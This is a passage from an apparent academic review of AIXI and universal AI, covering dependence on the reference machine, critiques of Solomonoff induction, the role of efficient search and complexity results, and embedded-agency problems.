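Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that runs for a fixed number of cycles, $m$. Their machine reads $m$ extra bits before each program, one per cycle, and each bit determines whether the agent's two actions are swapped in that cycle. So for every program that rewards left in a given cycle, an equally long program rewards right. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

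Leike and Hutter say that both machines should count as unnatural. The machine for the indifference prior has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same. Nobody who wanted AIXI to succeed would choose either machine, but AIXI's definition allows both, so the reason for rejecting them has to come from outside the definition.

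### Optimality relative to a machine

AIXI has optimality properties that don't depend on the machine, which its supporters could cite in its defense. One is Pareto optimality, but every other policy has it too.

Suppose another policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then take different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The argument works for any $\pi$, including one that always goes left, so Pareto optimality rules out no policy.

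The Legg–Hutter measure ranks policies, but the ranking also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter take an AIXI agent based on one machine and look at its first action. They choose another machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where this action leads to the lowest reward forever and every other first action leads to the highest reward forever. Under the new machine, the original AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

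If the measure of intelligence is held fixed, an AIXI agent with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. If the measure can vary, then for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal machine that can be used to define the measure so that the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI still has the highest score on its own machine, as premise 2 says, but this claim is much weaker if almost any computable policy can score close to the maximum on some other machine. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but they conclude that "AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). Because Hutter invented AIXI, this conclusion is a concession as well as a criticism.

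### Whether the prior justifies Occam's razor

Philosophers raise a more general form of the same objection. AIXI's prior seems neutral partly because it expresses Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. The prior would need no further defence if simplicity had an objective measure and the mathematics showed that preferring simpler explanations leads to good predictions.

This measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, however. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that so far consists of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. In a language with different basic operations, the second program could be the shorter one. Neth calls machines that use such a language "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which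 describes things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. An agent with a gruesome machine would predict a one after ten zeros, and it would be following Occam's razor just as faithfully as an agent that used Python.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction works. If someone lists all the hypotheses and uses any computable rule to give them positive weights that add up to at most 1, the weighted mixture is still a universal prior for some reference machine. On any data, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. (The loss for each symbol is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it.) For a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits. The bound holds for any positive weight, whether the hypothesis got it for being simple or for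 some other reason.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, as defenders of Occam's razor can point out. Infinitely many weights with a finite total must approach zero, and since only finitely many programs fall below any given length, the weights must approach zero as programs get longer. But this does not determine which of two particular programs should have the higher weight, and whether AIXI ever goes right depends on that.

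Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't favour one prediction method over another, because for any method that a computer can run, one can find a universal machine and a set of finite limits that make it count as an approximation. He thinks researchers would do better to study the inductive bias of their methods, meaning the assumptions that make a method succeed on some kinds of data and fail on others.

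### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot combine two of their standard replies to critics. The first is that, although the prior depends on the machine, the predictions of different machines almost surely converge as the data grow. The second is that, although nobody can compute the prior, computers can approximate it.

Every computable approximation of the universal prior fails on some computable sequence. As in the proof that the universal prior is incomputable, one can use the approximation's own predictions to construct a sequence on which it never does better than guessing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963. The approximation gives this infinite sequence a probability of zero, and another approximation may give zero to different sequences. If two priors disagree about which sequences are impossible, the theorem that they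 converge no longer applies.

Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that all bits are zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives another zero a probability of one half, while the second gives it a probability of 1. Both predictors are computable, but more data will never make their predictions converge. Neth also cites a proof by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when two priors differ in this way, at least one must give a nonzero probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

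Neth doubts that an agent could hold the incomputable prior and use approximations only to calculate with it, because any agent we could physically build can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior.

The dilemma may matter little in practice, because generating a sequence in a predictor's blind spot requires running the predictor itself, and few natural processes are likely to do that. But it bears on the claim that only computing power is missing. An approximation with a thousand times as much computing power is still computable, so it also has a blind spot, and its defenders still need to justify their choice of machine.

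### Looking for a natural machine

One possible response is to rely only on results that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorems in algorithmic information theory have this property, and it recommends treating only such results as predictions of a theory. This suits a theory that can leave some questions open, but an agent has to act in every cycle, and AIXI's actions depend on the choice of machine.

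Müller tried to derive a natural choice from the machines themselves by averaging over all universal machines, giving more weight to those that other machines can imitate with short interpreters. A contrived machine would then get very little weight, since imitating it takes a long program. But the weights have to be consistent with each other, and Müller found that no set of weights meets this requirement.

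Another proposal accepts only machines that have short interpreters to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The proposal may also fail to exclude dogmatic machines with simple policies. The interpreter from the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one can be very short, and the length of the interpreter in the other direction depends on the complexity of the policy $\pi$, which is low for a policy like always going left.

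In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness write that there is no canonical universal machine. For a practical intelligence test, they consider machines that resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, for instance, but they choose a very simple machine for their first tests. They expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could train on samples before the test. The dogmatic prior shows that this is not guaranteed, because an agent that follows its dogma throughout training learns nothing about the alternatives.

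A very simple machine is a sensible convention. Anyone who adopts one has a complete definition of AIXI, which makes premise 3 true as it stands. But they can't then claim that the agent is unbiased, because another simple machine could lengthen one program by 10 bits relative to its rival, which would multiply the horizon needed for exploration by about 1,000. A machine with physics built in might make a better agent, but only because its designers already know some physics.

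### Adding knowledge through data

Rathmanner and Hutter propose to leave the machine unchanged and give the predictor a large body of knowledge before it starts, in the extreme case all of science. Even a short new sequence would then come at the end of a very long one, so the choice of machine would hardly affect the predictions.

This reply is strong for prediction, and it also helps an agent if the knowledge covers actions the agent has not tried. A single record of someone departing from $\pi$ and receiving a reward would refute the environment $\nu$, which predicts a reward of 0 after any departure. However, someone who chose the machine after seeing the records could favor an environment in which departures start to earn 0 only after the records end. The reply therefore works only if the choice of machine doesn't depend on the data, and even then the agent needs knowledge that other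 people have gathered. AIXI already has unlimited computation, so that knowledge would help it more than additional processors would.

Agents with an extra rule for exploring don't need such a library. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, for example, converges to optimal behaviour on average whichever universal machine defines its prior, but only by taking actions that it may expect to be very dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

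Genewein and colleagues write in their 2026 report that many regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data from interesting sources as possible and train an approximately universal predictor or agent on it. Like a well-chosen machine, the data would make the hypotheses that matter in our world more probable from the start.

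If they are right, a general agent needs a great deal of information about the world it will act in, and somebody has to decide which sources are interesting. More computing power would let developers train on more data and run larger simulations. But a simulation can teach an agent about the real world only as far as its rules match the real world's, and people had to learn those rules by observation and experiment.

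## Whether efficient search is the hard part of intelligence

Even with a well-chosen reference machine and plenty of data, an agent still has to find the programs that explain its experience and the plans that earn it reward. AIXI does this by considering every program and every plan. Many critics think that this skips the difficult part of intelligence. Their objection has five steps:

1. AIXI finds good hypotheses and plans by trying all of them.
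2. If trying everything is free, any method of solving a problem looks trivial.
3. Real learners can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so their main task is to find good ones without trying the rest.
4. AIXI's definition contains no method for doing this.
5. Therefore, AIXI leaves out the hard part of intelligence.

The second step goes too far. A program could print every lost play of Sophocles by printing every text of a suitable length, but nobody could tell which of the texts were his. Trying everything solves a problem only if some test picks out the right answer. Solomonoff and Hutter supplied such a test for prediction and action in general. Unlimited computing power also doesn't determine when an agent should explore or which reference machine it should use. AIXI's definition therefore contains real ideas, and the question is whether they are easier to find than a method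 of efficient search.

### What a learner needs besides a test

A good representation can make search unnecessary. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Anyone who understands numbers can see that this is impossible by counting the pigeons and holes, without trying any arrangements. But when the problem was written as a long logical formula about which pigeon goes into which hole, the standard programs of 2011 tried one arrangement after another, and the number of steps they took grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms can't avoid this exponential growth.

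Abstraction and reusing knowledge can save just as much. Suppose the right hypothesis is a 100-bit program that consists of five 20-bit parts. Trying whole programs takes up to $2^{100}$ attempts, or about $10^{30}$. A learner that can test each part separately needs at most $5\times2^{20}$, or about five million. If it can't test them separately but has a library of 1,000 parts from earlier tasks that includes the five it needs, it has to try at most $1{,}000^5=10^{15}$ combinations.

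Testing parts separately works only if a partly correct program does better than a wrong one. This isn't true of a combination lock, which stays shut until every number is right. Aaronson makes a similar point about evolution. A tornado in a junkyard could in principle assemble a Boeing 747, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of pieces. In simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables.

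A learner with limited computing power also has to choose what to compute, which AIXI never has to do. Someone planning a drive, for example, doesn't consider whether the road will turn to water halfway.

AIXI's defenders can correctly reply that some of the programs it considers use numbers, reusable parts and abstractions, and that AIXI benefits from them. But AIXI considers these programs only because it considers all programs, and its definition doesn't help anyone find them sooner.

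### Chess after minimax

Chess is a useful comparison because mathematicians could define perfect play long before machines played well. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo argued that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Minimax determines which by working backwards from the ends of all possible games. It resembles expectimax but assumes the opponent's strongest reply instead of averaging over replies. Yet Aaronson remarks that one can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

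Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about $10^{120}$ possible chess games of typical length. This matches Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the observable universe can have performed. Because a machine could not search every game, Shannon proposed that it look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reaches from features such as material and pawn structure, which is called an evaluation.

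The most important improvement to the search itself was alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers discovered independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It considers a second move and sees that the opponent could reply by taking its queen for nothing. The program can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because they can't make that move any better. It still chooses the same move that a full search to the same depth would have chosen.

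With 35 legal moves per position, looking 12 half-moves ahead without pruning means examining $35^{12}$ positions, or about $3.4\times10^{18}$. If the program always looks at the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about $2\times35^6$, or 3.7 billion. At 200 million positions per second, the first search takes 535 years and the second takes 18 seconds. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would need about 60 years to give the same improvement. (AIXI can't prune so easily, because one bad response lowers an average only in proportion to its probability.)

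Hardware mattered too. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second on 480 special chips. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, IBM's engineers roughly doubled its speed and expanded its evaluation to about 8,000 features. Later programs needed much less speed. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary computer at about 8 million positions per second.

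| Advance | Type | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta pruning | Pruning | Up to 900 million times fewer positions at a depth of 12 half-moves |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hardware and evaluation | 200 million positions per second, about 8,000 features |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | Mostly pruning and evaluation | World champion beaten at 1/25 of Deep Blue's speed |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Learned evaluation | About 1/1,000 as many positions per second as its strongest rival |

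DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluated chess positions so well that it beat the leading program, Stockfish, with far less search. But it had learned to evaluate them by playing tens of millions of games against itself on thousands of specialised chips, so computation during training had replaced much of the search during play. Cases like this are part of the evidence for Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computation tend to win in the end.

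Nevertheless, hardware alone would never have been enough. A program with perfect pruning but no way to evaluate unfinished games has to search to the end, which means about $10^{60}$ positions and would have taken Deep Blue around $10^{44}$ years. The claim in 1950 that chess lacked only computing power would therefore have been true of a machine with unlimited computation, but not of any machine that people could build. Chess is also an easier problem than AIXI's, because a chess program is given the rules and only has to search for moves, while AIXI has to search through hypotheses about what the rules are.

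### The giant lookup table

Aaronson argues that gaps like these are large enough to matter to philosophy. Computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, $n$, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. For $n=1{,}000$, $n^2$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He notes that the rule usually matches what is fast or slow in practice. It does have exceptions, since an algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is faster than one that takes $n^{10{,}000}$ until $n$ exceeds about 30 trillion.

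Aaronson's main example is a lookup table like the one Ned Block imagined. Suppose that nobody needs to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits with someone before concluding that they are conscious. A table could contain every possible conversation up to this length, together with the next reply. It would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages. Aaronson concludes that anyone who claims machines can never pass the test has to argue from the resources they would need, because computability alone is no obstacle.

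Other writers have drawn a bolder conclusion in reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could converse without understanding. They accept that a giant lookup table would not understand its replies, but argue that a compact and efficient program giving the same replies would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it could produce them with so few resources. Aaronson finds this response extremely interesting because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential use of computing resources decisive for whether a program has a mind, but he is reluctant to take a position on it.

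The table needs little time but an astronomical amount of memory, while AIXI can be defined in one line but needs more time than any computer has. For Aaronson, an efficient program's time, memory and length must all be small enough that one could understand how a physical system with about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses might run it. If concepts make it possible to keep all three small at once, AIXI can do without them, much like the table, because it doesn't have to meet all three limits.

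This won't persuade Legg and Hutter, who count a table as intelligent if it performs well enough, but it will persuade people who define intelligence by efficiency. Under either definition, anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine needs the compact, efficient program.

### What would follow if P equalled NP

The hidden difficulty would be much smaller if there were a fast, general search method. P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to complete. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, at least in the sense of taking polynomial time.

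Trying every possible proof of 1,000 bits takes $2^{1{,}000}$ attempts. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could instead find a proof of length $n$ in time proportional to $n$ or $n^2$. He wrote that such a machine could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

Much of learning would become easy in the same way. Suppose a learner wants to know whether some program of at most $\ell$ bits prints the agent's history within $t$ steps. For moderate values of $t$ this is an NP problem, because a proposed program can be checked by running it. With a fast method for such questions, the learner could first find the smallest $\ell$ for which such a program exists. It could then ask whether one of these shortest programs begins with a 0, and so on for each further bit. Finding a 1,000-bit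 program would take about 1,000 of these questions instead of up to $2^{1{,}000}$ trials.

This would show that the argument that only computation is missing is partly right, but the decisive advance would be an algorithm, which adding processors would not produce. Without the limit $t$, the learner would still face the halting problem. Planning over many cycles, with alternating maxima and averages, belongs to a class of problems called PSPACE, which might be hard even if P equalled NP. The new algorithm might also take $n^{10{,}000}$ steps, and the agent would still have to collect its own observations.

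Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P does not equal NP. If the assumption is correct, no efficient method can find the shortest fast program for every possible history, so a practical learner can succeed only on some histories.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers also relied on a stronger assumption about search. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the constant in the exponent, but not below some positive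 limit.

The hypothesis is false. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and these have held up. Both companies have versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16 without human input. Other researchers soon wrote simpler proofs, and a month later Cook reported a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

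Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But Fortnow explains that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for other NP problems such as the Traveling Salesman, where the best methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps. Extending the gain to all of NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

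The algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this running time just does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Like Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, it has an excellent guarantee that matters only for impossibly large inputs.

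The refutation weakens some arguments that search must be hard. Fortnow points out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need another justification. The refutation is also a reason not to assume that nobody will find a better method. Allender and Williams's *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) had already rejected a purported proof that satisfiability problems take nearly exhaustive search, because the published proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

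P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, but related problems were being solved quickly. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply large $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ operations, so the method Hutter considered in 2002, with about $n^2\log n$ operations, does not exist. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Within two months, AI results have shown that one famous search problem is easier than many people assumed and that some other calculations are hard.

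### Whether a short program is enough

General intelligence might need only a short program and a great deal of hardware. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) investigates this possibility for the prediction of computable sequences. By Legg's lenient standard, a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes, and it may use as much time and memory as it needs for each prediction.

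As in Putnam's argument, a second program can use any computable predictor $p$ to print a sequence in which $p$ gets every symbol wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than $p$, so the complexity of its sequence is at most $K(p)$ plus a constant $c$. If $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits, this sequence must have a complexity above $n$, and therefore

$$K(p) > n-c$$

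Legg's theorem shows that a computable predictor must contain about a million bits itself to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, however much hardware it runs on. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns all computable sequences, which is possible only because it is incomputable.

This doesn't necessarily refute the short program, because the million bits don't have to be knowledge about the world. Legg describes a predictor that runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and waits until exactly $h$ of them have printed the next symbol, where $h$ is the number that go on printing forever. The predictor needs $h$ to avoid waiting for programs that have stopped, and writing down $h$ takes up to about $n$ bits. A short predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. If a million random bits repeat forever, a simple program that looks for repetitions will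 eventually predict them perfectly.

Legg shows that the sequences that require long predictors take an enormous amount of computation to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th symbol, from some point onwards, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing $n$ symbols, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. Since $2^{400}$ exceeds Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the observable universe could have performed, this seems to cover any sequence that a physical process could produce. But after 400 symbols, the next prediction takes up to $2^{802}$ steps, or about $10^{241}$.

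A short program with enough hardware would therefore be sufficient for any realistic world, but this program works by exhaustive search. Legg's theorem does not rule out a short program, but it does not make one more practical. Legg also notes that a similar theorem holds when complexity includes computing time. Any fast predictor thus fails on some sequences that are nearly as fast to compute, so its designers have to hope that those sequences are rare where they use it.

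Legg extends these results to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the rewards. He also shows that, for $n$ above roughly 1,000, a given system of logic can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. He concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. If so, a mathematical definition of the goal can't replace building systems and finding out what they learn.

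### Whether learning from people is intractable

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024) restates their problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In this version, a learner receives examples of situations and how people behave in them. It has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves appropriately noticeably more often than chance.

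The proof uses another problem that researchers already know to be hard. Given examples with yes-or-no labels, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A successful learner could decide which by training on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance, so no such learner can be efficient if the decision problem is intractable.

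Guerzhoy objects that the examples in this problem may come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is highly structured: chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on the contrived examples, in which case it could not solve the hard problem. The same proof would show that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, although neural networks were doing this by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

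This objection is convincing, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The structure of the data might still make learning intractable, but van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove this for human behaviour in particular.

Their theorem is more of a problem for AIXI than for ordinary machine learning, because AIXI is supposed to learn in every computable environment, including contrived ones. If the underlying problem is intractable, any efficient version of AIXI must do badly in some environments that have short, fast programs. Such a version needs an inductive bias that fits the data it will encounter. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional neural network, whose design suits natural images. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect this conclusion, because the theorem relies on the general hardness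 of NP problems.

### Typical worlds and useful ideals

AIXI's defenders can use Guerzhoy's reply too. If we can infer little about ImageNet from a worst-case hardness theorem, we can also infer little from it about how hard it would be to approximate AIXI in a world like ours. Programs for satisfiability problems regularly solve industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables, even though they can fail to solve a formula about 1,001 pigeons. Our world may likewise have regularities that make good hypotheses easy to find. If so, AIXItl's exponential running time would be due more to a poor search method than to the difficulty of the task.

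This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is intractable, but it doesn't support the claim that only computing power is missing. A person, or a process such as evolution or training, still has to find a method that exploits the regularities. AIXI's prior favours short programs, but as Hutter's example of RSA encryption showed, a short program can take impossibly long to run.

Another defence is that an ideal can guide research without providing a way to reach it, as minimax did for chess. Minimax gave every position an exact value, so programmers knew what their evaluations were supposed to estimate. It also allowed them to prove that alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search. For endgames with up to seven pieces, computers have calculated the exact results and stored them in tables, which programmers can use to check their evaluations.

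In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) similarly hoped that incomputable models such as AIXI would someday lead to powerful computable ones. He admitted that the practical methods so far were "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". Eighteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still use the theory as a guide. They treat universal AI as the well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, which gives them a formal basis for discussing systems beyond the human level.

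However, AIXI is harder to use as a guide than minimax. The rules of chess fix the value of a position, and a computer can calculate that value in a simple endgame. The value of an action for AIXI depends on the reference machine, and no program can calculate it exactly in general. Researchers therefore usually can't measure how far a practical agent's choices are from AIXI's.

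## Agents that are part of their world, and where reward comes from

Even if someone could calculate AIXI's actions exactly, the equation would still leave out that any agent people build runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts in, and that somebody has to decide what earns it a reward. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) argues that because of these two omissions, Hutter's setting doesn't fully describe the task of a real agent. If it did, Soares writes, the problem of general intelligence "would be reduced to one of approximating AIXI".

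### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can damage her and she can modify herself.

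AIXI, like Alexei, is by definition separate from its environment. Its hypotheses are programs, and because AIXI is incomputable, no program can simulate a world containing a working AIXI. A hypothesis could describe the agent's arms, its battery and the case of its computer, but not the calculation inside. If AIXI were part of its own environment, the true environment would be missing from its hypotheses.

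AIXI therefore plans as if the same perfect calculation, represented by each "max" in its equation, will choose its action in every later cycle. A blow to the computer or a change to its code would damage that calculation, but no hypothesis can replace a "max" with a worse one. AIXI can represent only the outward effects of such damage, for example with a program that ignores all later actions or stops producing output.

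Demski and Garrabrant point out that an incomputable world affects AIXI's predictions less than its actions, because the bound on its prediction loss still holds there. But the theorems about how well AIXI acts all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and nobody knows whether it acts well when that isn't the case.

### An action whose result the agent never sees

An environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows what an agent can't learn about its own destruction. In every cycle, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives, say by crushing the agent's computer. The first reward counts ½, the second ¼, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, while always taking the risk is worth

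$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

An agent that knows the odds chooses the safe action. Suppose instead that the agent assigns a probability of 60% to this hypothesis and 40% to a harmless version in which the risky action always gives a reward of 2. Always taking the risk then has an expected value of 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent takes it.

If the agent survives, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of danger to 43%. After ten survivals, it is about 0.15%. If the danger is real, only one agent in 1,024 survives all ten times, but every survivor has become more confident that the action is safe. Only the agent's death would prove it wrong, and a dead agent observes nothing. An agent that starts with a probability of danger above 75% never takes the risk, so it doesn't learn the truth either.

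Watching other machines might help AIXI predict the effects of its own destruction. If AIXI saw several robots crushed, a program in which AIXI's camera sits on a similar robot would predict that the picture goes dark and the rewards stop if that robot is crushed too. Another program could treat AIXI as an exception whose rewards continue. No observation AIXI can make while it survives will contradict this second program, so that program's weight depends on the reference machine.

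### When thinking has physical effects

Soares describes a game that AIXI's framework can't express. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one with a simple action, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box measures the heat from the agent's computer, and the box destroys the prizes if the computer gets too hot. In AIXI's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, but here the reward also depends on how much computation the agent used to choose them.

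A reader of the accompanying blog post, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), asked why sensors couldn't include this heat in the agent's observations. The agent could then notice the heat and might learn that certain actions tend to go with it. But AIXI has no action for thinking less, so it could not use the warning to stop calculating before it lost the prizes.

Limiting the agent to small hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose a predictor runs a million programs for up to a million steps each per cycle. It may need a trillion steps per cycle, and simulating a world that contains it would take at least as many. That is far over the limit of a million steps per program, so the predictor assigns its own existence a probability of zero. A faster computer could allow a higher limit, but the predictor would then need more steps too.

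*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the missing theory naturalized induction. The theory would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the agent's performance in them. Solomonoff and Hutter answered these questions only for an agent that is separate from its world.

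Demski and Garrabrant say they would be happy with a theory that nobody could run, provided it explained agents like Emmy, so their objection to AIXI is not that it is too slow. In their view, an embedded agent has to solve different kinds of problems from the one AIXI solves, and better approximations of AIXI would not remove those problems.

One such problem is that an agent's knowledge of its own behaviour can interfere with its choices. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. It would take the $5 if it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the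 statement would therefore make it true. Löb's theorem says that if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself. So an agent with enough time to search finds the proof and takes the $5, whereas one that stopped sooner would take the $10.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to let a single program generate the entire history, including the agent's own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts its actions and its observations with the same universal prior. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this agent would fail.

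Wyeth and Hutter found that the joint prior can fail in a simple environment, where the agent's action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward is the same digit. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint prior assigns to the reward matching the action never settles near 1. Under the ordinary AIXI prior, that probability settles near 1 for every sequence of actions, because this prior takes actions as given inputs and does not have to predict them.

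The result is limited because the troublesome action sequences are incomputable and the proof lets an adversary choose them. Joint AIXI might never act in this way, so it is unknown whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Rescaling its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

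Orseau and Ring (2012) had gone much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which defines a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. In the extreme case, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this version may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares adds that it requires a probability distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, and that finding such a distribution is a large part of the problem.

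### Two AIXIs in one world

AIXI can't model another AIXI for the same reason it can't model itself. Suppose two of them play matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Each player's environment contains the other, so neither has a true hypothesis about its environment. Replacing AIXI with ordinary programs doesn't solve this, because two programs that simulate each other to predict the next move never finish.

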